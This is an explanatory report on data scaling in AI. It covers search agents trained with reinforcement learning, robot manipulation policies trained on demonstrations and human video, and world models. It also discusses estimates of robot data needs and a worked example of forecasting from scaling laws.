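A search agent is a language model that writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. It depends on the retriever more heavily than a person who searches once does. If a question requires five documents and each search independently has an 80% chance of finding the one it needs, the agent finds all five only 33% of the time. A better retriever, with a 90% chance per search, raises this to 59%. With the original retriever, an agent that notices each failure and tries once more with a new query, again with an 80% chance, finds all five 82% of the time. Learning when to search again can therefore improve results more than a considerably better retriever does.

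Developers can teach this skill with reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, as they do for mathematics, so nobody has to record examples of good searches. Search-R1, a system from 2025, learned this way from about 170,000 questions in two public collections. Later that year, Pengcheng Jiang and colleagues reported better results with only 2,400 training questions. Their system, s3, trains one model only to search and leaves a separate model to write the answer. The search model is rewarded for how much that answer improves on the one a single ordinary search would have given.

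The comparison does not show that extra questions are useless, because the training method changed along with the amount of data. s3 gives no reward for questions that a single search would have answered, which may make each training question more informative. The agent can also attempt the same question many times and get different search results each time, so it learns from more data than the number of questions suggests. It starts from a language model that can already read and write queries, so it mainly has to learn when to search and what to look for from the 2,400 questions.

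## Robots trained on recorded manipulation

Trial and error is harder for a robot than for a search agent, which can easily attempt the same question thousands of times. A robot's attempts take real time and can break things, so developers usually start with imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. People make the recordings by steering a robot remotely or by doing the task themselves with a hand-held gripper that tracks its own movement.

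### How a policy learns to copy

Each training example pairs what the cameras and sensors recorded at one moment with what the demonstrator did next. Lumo-1, a policy that the robot maker Astribot describes in *Mind to Hand* (2025), predicts up to 40 steps of movement at once, which covers 1.33 seconds at 30 steps a second. It starts from a model pretrained on images and text. Astribot sorted recorded movements into a library of standard ones, including 150 for the left arm, and for much of training the policy learns to predict the next standard movement as a language model predicts the next token.

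Many other policies output movements directly as numbers. The simplest measure of their error is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded movements, but this works poorly when there are several good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrators reach around the left side of a box and half around the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error is to reach straight into the box. A diffusion policy avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them, step by step, into one plausible movement.

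Hours are only a rough measure of robot data. An hour recorded at 30 readings a second contains 108,000 readings, but neighbouring ones are nearly identical, and the number of separate demonstrations depends on the task. According to *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), the robotics company Generalist fitted about 50 demonstrations of short tasks into five minutes, which comes to about 600 an hour. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a robot takes more than ten minutes to pack a suitcase, and at that pace an hour would hold fewer than six demonstrations.

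During training, the policy predicts only from situations that a demonstrator reached, but on a robot it has to continue from wherever its own last movement left the arm. If the gripper ends up a centimetre too far to the left, the next camera image differs slightly from those in the training data, the next prediction is slightly worse, and the gripper may drift further.

A simplified calculation illustrates how such errors compound. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of taking the robot outside the situations in its training data, and the robot never recovers. In a test on recorded data, the policy would make an average of 0.3 bad steps over 300 steps, or ten seconds, because the test puts it back on course after each one. Without those corrections, the robot would spend an average of 41 steps off course. If the task were twice as long, the averages would be 0.6 and 149. Stéphane Ross and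 Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss in performance from these errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Real policies can recover from some errors if their training data includes similar situations. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, therefore advise starting each demonstration with the gripper at a different height and angle. They found that without this variation, a policy works only from certain starting positions.

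### Variety against repetition

Lin and colleagues studied what kind of extra data helps a policy work in places where it wasn't trained. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. Most of their experiments used two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad. Testers scored each stage without knowing which policy was running, and a perfect performance counted as 1.

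The researchers varied the objects alone, the environments alone, and then both together. In the combined experiment, they recorded demonstrations in 32 environments, each with its own object, and tested the policies in eight new environments with new objects. The table compares policies trained on about 450 demonstrations in total, spread over different numbers of environments.

| Environments | Demonstrations in each | Score, computer mouse | Score, pouring |
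|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

On the mouse task, spreading the same number of demonstrations over eight times as many environments more than doubled the score. Keeping the 32 environments and using eight times as many demonstrations raised it only from 0.85 to 0.92. The difference was smaller for pouring, where the extra environments added 0.18 and the extra demonstrations added 0.10.

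New objects were easier to handle than new environments. Training on eight objects gave a score of about 0.8 on both tasks, while training in eight environments gave 0.60 on the mouse task and 0.69 on pouring.

Lin and colleagues found that the gap between a policy's score and a perfect 1 fell roughly as a power of the number of objects or environments. Their scores on the mouse task when both varied imply an exponent of about 0.68, so 2.8 times as many environments would halve the gap. They found no clear power law for the number of demonstrations within a fixed set of environments, and scores levelled off at about 50 per environment.

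The researchers then used this method for two new tasks, with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In 40 trials of each task in new environments, the policies succeeded 87.5% of the time at folding towels and 90% at unplugging chargers. The policies' vision component had already been trained on a large collection of images. On pouring, the same design scored 0.90 with this earlier training and 0.03 with random starting parameters.

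The power law may not extend much further. Lin and colleagues' fit implies that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environments, 37 times as many as they tested. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, trained policies on 1 to 16 types of object and tested them on new types. An exponential curve fitted their scores better than a power law on both tasks. So did a curve that levels off below a perfect score, although on one task the difference was tiny. Five points per curve are too few to show whether more types of object would eventually make the policy almost perfect.

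### Pretraining on many tasks

Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied GO-1, a policy pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on a few. The pretraining data came from AgiBot World, a collection of more than 1 million demonstrations of 217 everyday tasks, all recorded on one type of robot. The researchers fine-tuned GO-1 to wipe a table, fold shorts, pour water and make a sandwich. They ran ten trials of each task in familiar surroundings, ten with visual distractions, and ten with new objects and surroundings.

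They first compared three ways of choosing a tenth of the collection. A random tenth of each task's demonstrations led to an average score of 0.46. A tenth from the tasks most relevant to the four tests led to only 0.36, even though more of its demonstrations used the skills the tests required (71% against 59%). A tenth from a limited set of scenes led to 0.33. Variety therefore helped more than relevance, at least when fine-tuning supplied examples of the target tasks anyway.

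Next, Shi and colleagues increased the amount of pretraining data while keeping it varied.

| Pretraining demonstrations | Average score | Gap to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 250,000 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 1 million | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The first 100,000 demonstrations raised the score by 0.19, and the next 900,000 raised it by 0.11. Shi and colleagues fitted a power law to the gap, with D as the number of demonstrations:

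gap = 1.24 × D^−0.08

With an exponent of 0.08, halving the gap takes about 5,800 times as much data (2^(1/0.08)). The fit includes the policy without pretraining, which the researchers plotted at its number of fine-tuning demonstrations because a power law can't include a point at zero. This treats fine-tuning and pretraining data as interchangeable, which they probably aren't. The three pretrained policies alone give an exponent of about 0.10, so halving the gap would take roughly a thousand times as much data. Even with that exponent, raising the score from 0.58 to 0.79 would take about a billion demonstrations.

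Cleaning the data took far less work than collecting more. People perform the same movement at different speeds, so the recordings pair nearly identical images with different actions. Shi and colleagues trained a small model to predict the typical speed in each situation, then stretched or compressed the recordings to match. When GO-1 was pretrained on a tenth of the collection, this raised its average score from 0.46 to 0.53. Without the adjustment, GO-1 reached that score with 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

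Variety in the type of robot mattered less than many researchers had assumed. Shi and colleagues pretrained one policy only on AgiBot World and another on a public collection from 22 types of robot. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task from a different robot, the AgiBot World policy averaged 0.43 and the other 0.38. The two collections also differ in quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing robots.

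### A survey of 327 papers

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for experiments that measured success at different scales. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment with at least three data points and analysed 131 curves for data quantity. The scaling exponent averaged 0.28, with a median of 0.22. It was higher for tasks like those in training (0.39) than for unfamiliar ones (0.16).

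The next table converts several exponents into the increase needed to halve the error or the gap to a perfect score, ignoring any floor.

| Source | What increases | Exponent | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, mouse task | Environments, each with a new object | 0.68 | 2.8× |
| Sartor and Thompson, familiar tasks | Mostly demonstrations | 0.39 | 6× |
| Sartor and Thompson, median | Mostly demonstrations | 0.22 | 24× |
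| Sartor and Thompson, unfamiliar tasks | Mostly demonstrations | 0.16 | 87× |
| Shi and colleagues | Pretraining demonstrations | 0.08 to 0.10 | about 1,000× to 5,800× |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies count. A new environment brings new lighting, furniture and objects, while another demonstration in the same environment may add almost nothing new. In addition, most pretraining demonstrations are of tasks other than the one tested.

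The survey's individual curves are weak evidence. In the median experiment, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest. The formula has three adjustable constants, so it can often pass almost exactly through three points whether or not the relationship is a power law. Some of the fits imply an error rate of about −15% with unlimited data, which is impossible. Sartor and Thompson also restricted their analysis to exponents between 0 and 1, which covered 87% of the experiments. They warn that many studies test policies on conditions that overlap with the training data, and that researchers tend not to publish tasks on which every model failed.

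They conclude that robots improve faster with data than language models do. But the comparison means little, because they compare failure rates on robot tasks with the loss of language models and take the language exponents from a formula with no minimum loss. The best results from each experiment averaged 67% success, while they expect many industrial and household uses to require 99% or more.

### Generalist's measurements

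Companies have trained policies on much larger private datasets. Generalist trained GEN-0, which it announced in November 2025, on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. People made the recordings with devices they wore or held, and pretraining used no robot data. The company itself measured all the results for the GEN models.

In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company pretrained models on different amounts of this data and then fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. More pretraining lowered the error in predicting the next action on all 16. The error followed a power law:

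L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of recorded action sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants for each set of tasks. Generalist uses the formula to predict the error on clothes handling after pretraining on 1 billion sequences. The company doesn't state the exponent, so readers can't work out how much data a given improvement would take.

Model size limited how much the models could learn from the data. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 billion and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist compares the early plateau with ossification, which Hernandez and colleagues had found in much smaller language models.

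On real robots, more pretraining raised success rates after fine-tuning on only 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, up to 99% success on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data.

Generalist also concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than its volume. It compared eight pretraining datasets from several suppliers, and on dexterous tasks the worst led to about 5% more prediction error than the best. The company doesn't give the sizes of these datasets, so the comparison can't show how much quality matters relative to volume. Combining two collections from one supplier gave a higher prediction error than using either alone, but the combination did better than either on a second measure, which penalises movements that a demonstrator would be unlikely to make.

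GEN-1 followed in April 2026, trained on more than half a million hours of data. Generalist compared it on three tasks with GEN-0 and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. The rise in success rate from 19% to 64% is the clearest evidence for pretraining, because both policies have the same basic design. The rise from 64% to 99% must have other causes besides data. The failure rate fell from 36% to 1% while the dataset roughly doubled. For data alone to explain that, the exponent would have to be above 5, far higher than in any study in the previous table. Generalist credits more computing power, better algorithms,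 reinforcement learning and human guidance as well as data. It adds that not every task it tried reached 99%.

GEN-1.5, a robot policy from August 2026, can learn a task in context. Generalist put a recording of one 3- to 12-second demonstration into the policy's 30-second input. Across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the policy succeeded 59% of the time with no change to its parameters. After ten training steps on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

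The company doesn't disclose how many hours of data GEN-1.5 learned from, how many parameters it has, or how many trials it ran on each task. Pretraining lasted more than eight months, and the company changed the model's design several times during that time. The results therefore show what large-scale pretraining can produce, but not how much of the improvement came from data.

Other developers have found similar trends. Xiaomi trained a policy with about 5 billion parameters on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, the error on held-out recordings fell with each increase in data, and the policy overfitted on the two smallest datasets. Increasing the model from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion parameters helped less than adding data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates rose as pretraining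 grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of real robot data. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), more demonstrations also improved a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions, and the gains carried over to planning.

### The price of precision

These studies all test how well a policy handles new tasks or surroundings. A factory robot may instead do the same job in the same place all day, but with very little room for error. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to measure how much data such precise work requires. In the main task, a robot arm inserts a square peg into a square hole, at clearances ranging from 10 mm down to 4 mm.

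At each clearance, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. The exponent was 0.72 at 10 mm but only 0.19 at 4 mm, so halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as much data with the loosest fit and 38 times as much with the tightest. Xu and colleagues combined the results in one formula for the number of demonstrations, N, needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

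P is the clearance, and m and n are constants for that success rate. The limit c, 2.35 mm for this system, is the clearance at which the required data becomes infinite. As P approaches c, m / (P − c) grows without bound, and N grows even faster because the formula gives its logarithm. The table uses the published constants with a base-2 logarithm, because they agree with the paper's other fits only in that base.

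| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The larger figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, where training sets typically had 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. Still, tightening the fit from 10 mm to 4 mm multiplies the estimated data needed for 50% success by 17, and for 90% success by more than 10,000.

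Better equipment or cleaner demonstrations can lower the limit, c. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm, while changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The program that produced the original demonstrations made two small corrections at the entrance to the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 mm. A more direct program succeeded only about half the time, but its successful attempts made better training data. According to Xu and colleagues, the corrections made it harder for the policy to infer the next action from the images, much as uneven speeds did in Shi and colleagues' recordings.

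The law comes from simulated tasks, with one training run for each combination of data quantity and clearance. The policies were not pretrained on other manipulation tasks. A pretrained model such as GEN-1 might need far fewer demonstrations for a tight fit, but Generalist has not published results broken down by clearance.

### Lower prediction error and reliable robots

Generalist and Xiaomi base their scaling curves on prediction error, which is an imperfect guide to how well a robot works. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of their pouring policy on the same data. They adjusted every parameter in the vision component for the first version, and only a small set of added parameters for the second. The second version had a lower squared error on new recordings (0.0049 against 0.0060) but also a lower score on the robot (0.72 against 0.90).

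Average error weights every moment equally. A six-second demonstration contains 180 readings, of which perhaps six cover the moment when the gripper closes. Suppose one policy has the same error at every reading, while a second has three times as much error in those six readings but 20% less in the other 174. The second policy's average error is 13% lower, yet it may drop the object far more often. Tests on recordings also miss compounding errors.

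The two measures agree better when only the amount of data changes. As Lin and colleagues added environments and objects to the pouring task, the prediction error fell and the robot's score rose, with a correlation of −0.98. But when they varied only the objects, the error rose at 16 objects even though the robot did better. A power law like GEN-0's is therefore reasonable evidence that more pretraining data helps, but a customer can't use it to predict how often the robot will fail.

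Even a high success rate can leave a lot of work for people. GEN-1 takes about 12 seconds to fold a box, so it can fold up to 300 an hour. At a 99% success rate, it would fail about three times an hour.

Checking each step before starting the next can stop small errors from compounding. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that turns a few demonstrations into reusable steps, carries out each one with robot tools and checks the outcome before continuing. Without further training, the system averaged 99.9% success on four sets of simulated tasks and 92.4% on versions with altered conditions. Nie and colleagues hypothesize that errors on future tasks will fall as a power of the amount of useful experience the robot has stored, but they have not measured an exponent.

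## Teaching robots from human video

Robots can also learn from video of people working with their bare hands. A hand-held gripper slows its user down, but someone wearing a camera on their head can cook, sew or mend a phone as usual. Everyday objects also suit bare hands, because "humans have designed the world for human hands," as the roboticist Jeffrey Ichnowski says in CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*.

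Such video is also varied. At Nvidia, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) gathered 20,854 hours of first-person video for *EgoScale*, mostly from homes, shops and workplaces. The video covers 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects, whereas Lin and colleagues trained their robot policies on data from only 32 environments.

But a video contains no commands for a robot's motors. It doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes an egg, and the hand often hides the point of contact. A robot's body also differs from a person's. It may have a two-fingered gripper instead of a hand, and its arms may not reach as far.

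### Turning video into training data

Zheng and colleagues first estimate how the hands moved. Software tracks the camera and locates 21 points on each hand in every frame. The movement of the wrist then becomes a training label:

ΔW_t = W_0^(−1) × W_t

W_t is the wrist's position and orientation at step t, and ΔW_t is the change since the start of the sequence. The label therefore doesn't depend on where the person stands or how their head moves. For the fingers, a program searches for the joint angles that bring a 22-joint robot hand closest to the human pose, a step called retargeting.

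Training has three stages. In pretraining, the policy learns to predict these movements from the images and a written instruction. In the second stage, it trains on matched recordings of people and a robot doing similar tabletop tasks, filmed from the same camera positions. Zheng and colleagues recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of the robot, across 344 tasks. Finally, they fine-tune the policy, usually on 100 robot demonstrations of the target task.

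The matched recordings are especially useful when robot data is very scarce. The policy scored 0.88 out of 1 at folding a shirt after training with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It scored 0.55 at unscrewing bottle caps, with the same number of demonstrations for each of three bottles. Policies trained without the human pretraining or without the matched stage failed.

A robot with simple grippers needs less detail. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, treat each human hand as a gripper. Its openness, g, depends on the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

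g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

Ma and colleagues combined five public collections of human video whose labels describe positions and directions in different ways. Converting the labels to one convention raised a simulated robot's success rate in unfamiliar scenes from 43.2% to 52.2%, with the same 1,000 hours of video.

The labels themselves matter even more. After pretraining on 1,000 hours of video without movement labels, the model succeeded in unfamiliar scenes 13.0% of the time. Labeling about half of the video raised this to 34.8%.

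### Three experiments

To measure the effect of quantity, Zheng and colleagues pretrained policies on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. They fine-tuned each policy on the same robot demonstrations and left out the matched stage. The five test tasks included sorting cards, using tongs and moving liquid with a syringe. The robot's average score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. Each average comes from only about 100 trials of two trained policies.

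The error in predicting hand movements in new videos fell at the same time:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then predict a negative error above about 3,000 hours. With D in thousands of hours, the predicted error falls from 0.024 to 0.015, which is plausible. Even then, it reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the curve has to flatten before that point.

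Ma and colleagues covered a wider range of data in simulation, where they could run 2,500 trials in each setting. They fine-tuned every model on 50 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks, all with the same plain background. As human video increased from 100 to 10,000 hours, the success rate with that background rose from 71.2% to 80.0%. With new backgrounds and table surfaces, it rose from 25.2% to 58.1%.

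The gains are probably larger in unfamiliar scenes because robot demonstrations already teach the policy to work in familiar ones. Results from a second version of the model fit this explanation. Its success rate in the familiar scene stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% with 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, about the same as with none. In unfamiliar scenes, its success rate rose from 49.1% to 73.2%.

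Ma and colleagues tested policies on a real robot after changing the tablecloth and the lighting. A policy with no pretraining on human video succeeded in one of 40 trials, while one pretrained on 50,000 hours of it succeeded in 27.

Human video also reduced the need for robot data, as pretraining does for other new tasks. In unfamiliar simulated scenes, a model with 5,000 hours of human video and five robot demonstrations per task beat a model with no human video and 50 demonstrations. When models were pretrained on 5,000 hours of either human video or robot recordings, the success rate in unfamiliar scenes was 52.3% with human video and 45.6% with robot recordings. *HumanScale* (2026) had also found lower prediction error with human video than with robot data. However, nearly all of Ma and colleagues' robot recordings came from two collections, so their result may partly reflect a lack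 of variety in the robot data.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, 2025) tested whether a robot could learn something that only people had demonstrated. For example, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by colour. The researchers added three to five hours of human video for each of four tasks during fine-tuning. Sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%, and success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%.

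These gains depended on earlier robot training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies pretrained on different shares of the scenes and tasks in their robot data. Human video gave no benefit to policies pretrained on 0% or 25% of the scenes and tasks, but clear gains at 75% and 100%. With no robot pretraining, the model represented human and robot images quite separately. The representations overlapped more as the variety of scenes and tasks increased, which may be why the policy could use the human video.

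Zheng's and Ma's policies benefited from human video without any robot pretraining, but this doesn't contradict Kareer and colleagues' result. Those policies later learned every test task from robot demonstrations, so they needed human video only for a better starting point. Kareer and colleagues' robot had to learn the new part of each task from a few hours of human video.

### Why the slopes differ

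The largest experiment so far is Dyna-2, by Dyna Robotics. According to *ZEGO* (2026), its average score on 14 physical tasks rose from 20% to 53% as human video increased from 1,000 hours to 1 million. The last column of the table shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in video.

| Experiment | Human video | Measure | Result | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Score with partial credit, real robot | 0.30 to 0.71 | about 32 points |
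| Ma and colleagues, familiar scene | 100 to 10,000 hours | Success, simulation | 71.2% to 80.0% | about 4 points |
| Ma and colleagues, unfamiliar scenes | 100 to 10,000 hours | Success, simulation | 25.2% to 58.1% | about 16 points |
| Dyna-2 | 1,000 to 1 million hours | Normalised score, real robot | 20% to 53% | 11 points |
| Kareer and colleagues, spice rack | 0 or 3 hours | Success, real robot | 32% to 71% | Not applicable |

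Zheng and colleagues' gains are hard to compare with Ma and colleagues' gains in familiar scenes, so the eightfold difference does not mean that the first method learns eight times as much from video. A partial-credit score can rise when a robot gets further through a task without finishing it. A policy that already succeeds 70% of the time has less room to improve than one that starts at 30%. The experiments also used different robots, tasks and amounts of fine-tuning data. Ma and colleagues trained with larger batches on their larger datasets, so some of their gain may come from extra computation.

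The slope also depends on how task variety changes with the number of hours. Ma and colleagues built one series of datasets that grew from 62 tasks at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks at 5,000 hours, and a second that covered all 2,288 tasks from the start. In unfamiliar scenes, the first series gained 4.7 points more per tenfold increase in hours. Both series end with the same 5,000-hour dataset, so the steeper line has to start lower, and a steep slope may just mean that the smallest dataset covered few tasks.

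In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these differences by keeping the robot data and the number of training steps fixed while they increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. They also compared vision-language-action models, which start from a model pretrained on images and text and learn to output movements, with world-action models, which also predict future video.

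On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in predicting wrist position fell by 20.2% for the first kind and 18.8% for the second. Errors for wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that mistakes in hand tracking hide small movements more than large ones. After fine-tuning, success on simulated kitchen tasks rose by about six points for both models, but with 240 trials per result, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

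The finger result is a reason to expect less from additional video for delicate work. Finger labels can still help, though. When Zheng and colleagues removed them, their robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Their collection was also about 11 times larger and included 829 hours with accurate hand tracking, so finger movements may need more video or better labels to improve.

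### Predicting what happens next

A world model learns from video to predict how a scene will change. It needs robot data mainly to learn how the robot's own movements affect the scene. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that Meta and its partners pretrained on more than 1 million hours of internet video, with no labels for movements. During training, the model receives a video with part of it hidden and predicts a compact numerical summary of the missing part instead of its pixels. This lets it ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

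The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach the model how a robot arm's movements change a scene. For each task, the robot receives a picture of the desired result, uses the model to predict the outcomes of possible movements, and chooses one whose predicted outcome is close to the picture. With no training on the specific tasks, robot arms in two laboratories used this method to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, which is much simpler than using a syringe.

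Newer world-action models produce the movements themselves. The second version of Ma and colleagues' model first generates a short video of what should happen next, then produces the movements to make it happen. Ma and colleagues also trained a model that could act with or without this step. Generating the video first raised its success rate in unfamiliar scenes from 48.4% to 57.0% but roughly doubled the computation before each set of movements.

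Robots trained on both human and robot data can do some tasks without any demonstrations of those tasks. Ma and colleagues trained a larger world-action model on 14,618 hours of robot data and tested it with a real robot on 20 new tasks, where it succeeded 20.0% of the time. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised this to 30.5%. When they made robot data half of every training batch, success on the harder tasks rose from 19% to 27%, but success on the easier ones fell from 42% to 31%.

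It is unclear whether predicting video will remain an advantage. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, world-action models had lower errors, but vision-language-action models gained more from additional video. In *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a panel discussion from the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅, a developer said his company found no fundamental difference between the two types of model once it had enough data.

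More video also improves some predictions much more than others. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, gave world models a starting image and a person's planned movements, and the models generated the video that should follow. The researchers then measured how far the predicted outlines of hands and objects overlapped with the real ones. A score of 1 would be perfect overlap, although tracking errors limit the highest measurable score to about 0.9. They fitted the scores with this formula:

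S(D) = S_max − c × D^(−α)

S_max is the score that unlimited data would approach. For models that received a moving skeleton of the person's arms and hands, it was 0.80 for hands but only 0.565 for objects. At 30,000 hours, the object score had already reached 93% of its limit. In one example, the hands are almost exactly where they should be, but the paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout.

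A model four times larger raised the limit for objects by only 0.034. At that rate, closing the gap between objects and hands would take about 4,000 times as many parameters. Dong and colleagues got a small improvement by focusing training on moving objects. They suspect that video lacks some necessary information, because an object's response depends on its weight, its stiffness and forces that a camera can't record. The limits are extrapolations and might not hold for models, such as V-JEPA 2, that don't predict pixels.

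Generalist objects to building robot models on top of pretrained video or language models. It trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch and calls such pretraining a "crutch" for developers who lack robot data. It rejects the label "world model" for GEN-1 because it would rather combine whatever methods serve a practical goal. The company doesn't report a version of GEN-1 that started from a pretrained video model, so its argument is untested. Its approach also requires a very large dataset of physical interaction, which few developers have.

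### How much data exists, and how much robots need

Language models could start from an existing stock of text, which Epoch AI estimated at about 300 trillion tokens in 2024. Potter points out that robotics has no comparable public stock. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "100,000-year data gap". The figure is the time a person would need to read all the text that large language models train on, or about 880 million hours of reading day and night.

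Tan Ping, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, estimates that useful robots may need 1 billion hours of data, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026). He bases this on how efficiently language models learn.

Some companies say the shortage is already easing. Generalist says data scarcity no longer limits the questions it can study. *机器人数据喷涌，但危险的信号也出现了* (彭, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a supplier, Mifeng, that has collected 1 million hours of data, about half of it showing people working with bare hands. Mifeng's chairman, Yao Maoqing, says the data bottleneck has eased, though he still expects general-purpose robots to need far more data. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims.

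| | Hours |
|---|---|
| Generalist's data | More than 500,000 |
| Mifeng's data | 1 million |
| Target of the retailer JD.com within two years | More than 10 million |
| Need for manipulation, by one estimate from the 虎嗅 panel | At least 100,000 to 1 million |
| Need according to Yao | Tens to hundreds of millions |
| Need according to Tan | 1 billion |

The estimates of how much data is needed differ by a factor of up to 10,000. One member of the 虎嗅 panel said that many such figures are just converted from the token counts of language models. Nobody can confirm or refute them yet, because no developer has reached the stage they describe. He also argued that hours are a poor measure of data. A street-cleaning robot may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres of empty road, but a single plastic bag at a busy market junction can reveal a weakness in its sensors. He would stop collecting data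 for a task once additional data costs more than it is worth to the business.

Much of the recorded data is also unusable. A manager told 彭 that eight hours of controlling a robot remotely often produce only one useful hour. A supplier on the 虎嗅 panel said that a third to a half of first-person video is usable. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, a useful hour would cost $120 in labour with remote control and $30 to $45 with video. Remote control also requires a robot, which often costs $40,000 or more, according to a data vendor's post on Y Combinator's website.

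At the same wage, 1 billion useful hours of video would cost $30 billion to $45 billion in labour. Venture capital investment in humanoid robot companies reached nearly $12 billion in the first 11 months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Using existing web video avoids this labour cost, but Ma and colleagues kept less than half of the 90,000 hours they took from one collection of it.

Some of the money has already gone into methods that may not last. 彭 reports that a data centre in Beijing, which opened in March 2025 with 100 robots, has stopped operating. Its operator says it is converting the site for work on world models and 3D scene reconstruction.

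A robot that only has to do a few jobs may need very little training data. HumanEgo, a system from the University of Maryland, succeeded 92.5% of the time across four tasks after 30 minutes of human demonstrations for each, according to UMIACS, the university's computing institute. Broad ability is much harder to achieve. Dyna-2 scored an average of 53% across 14 tasks, even after training on 1 million hours of human video and fine-tuning on robot data.

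## Forecasting capability growth from data and scaling trends

Language models have a longer record than robots, and some forecasts of their progress are now old enough to check. To forecast progress from training data, a forecaster projects how much data and compute developers will use, uses a scaling law to predict the loss, converts the loss into task scores, and then judges what those scores mean for real work.

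### How the uncertainty grows

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time, so it completes 12% of tasks that need 20 correct steps. A forecaster wants to know how often its successors will complete such tasks three years from now.

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule, training tokens grow as the square root of compute. A forecast also needs an exponent for how fast the loss per step falls as data grows. The table assumes that this exponent is between 0.2 and 0.4 and that the loss has no floor.

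| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute per year | 4× | 5× | 6× |
| Compute after three years | 64× | 125× | 216× |
| Training tokens after three years | 8× | 11× | 15× |
| Exponent | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Loss per step (now 0.105) | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| Success on 20 steps (now 12%) | 25% | 36% | 49% |

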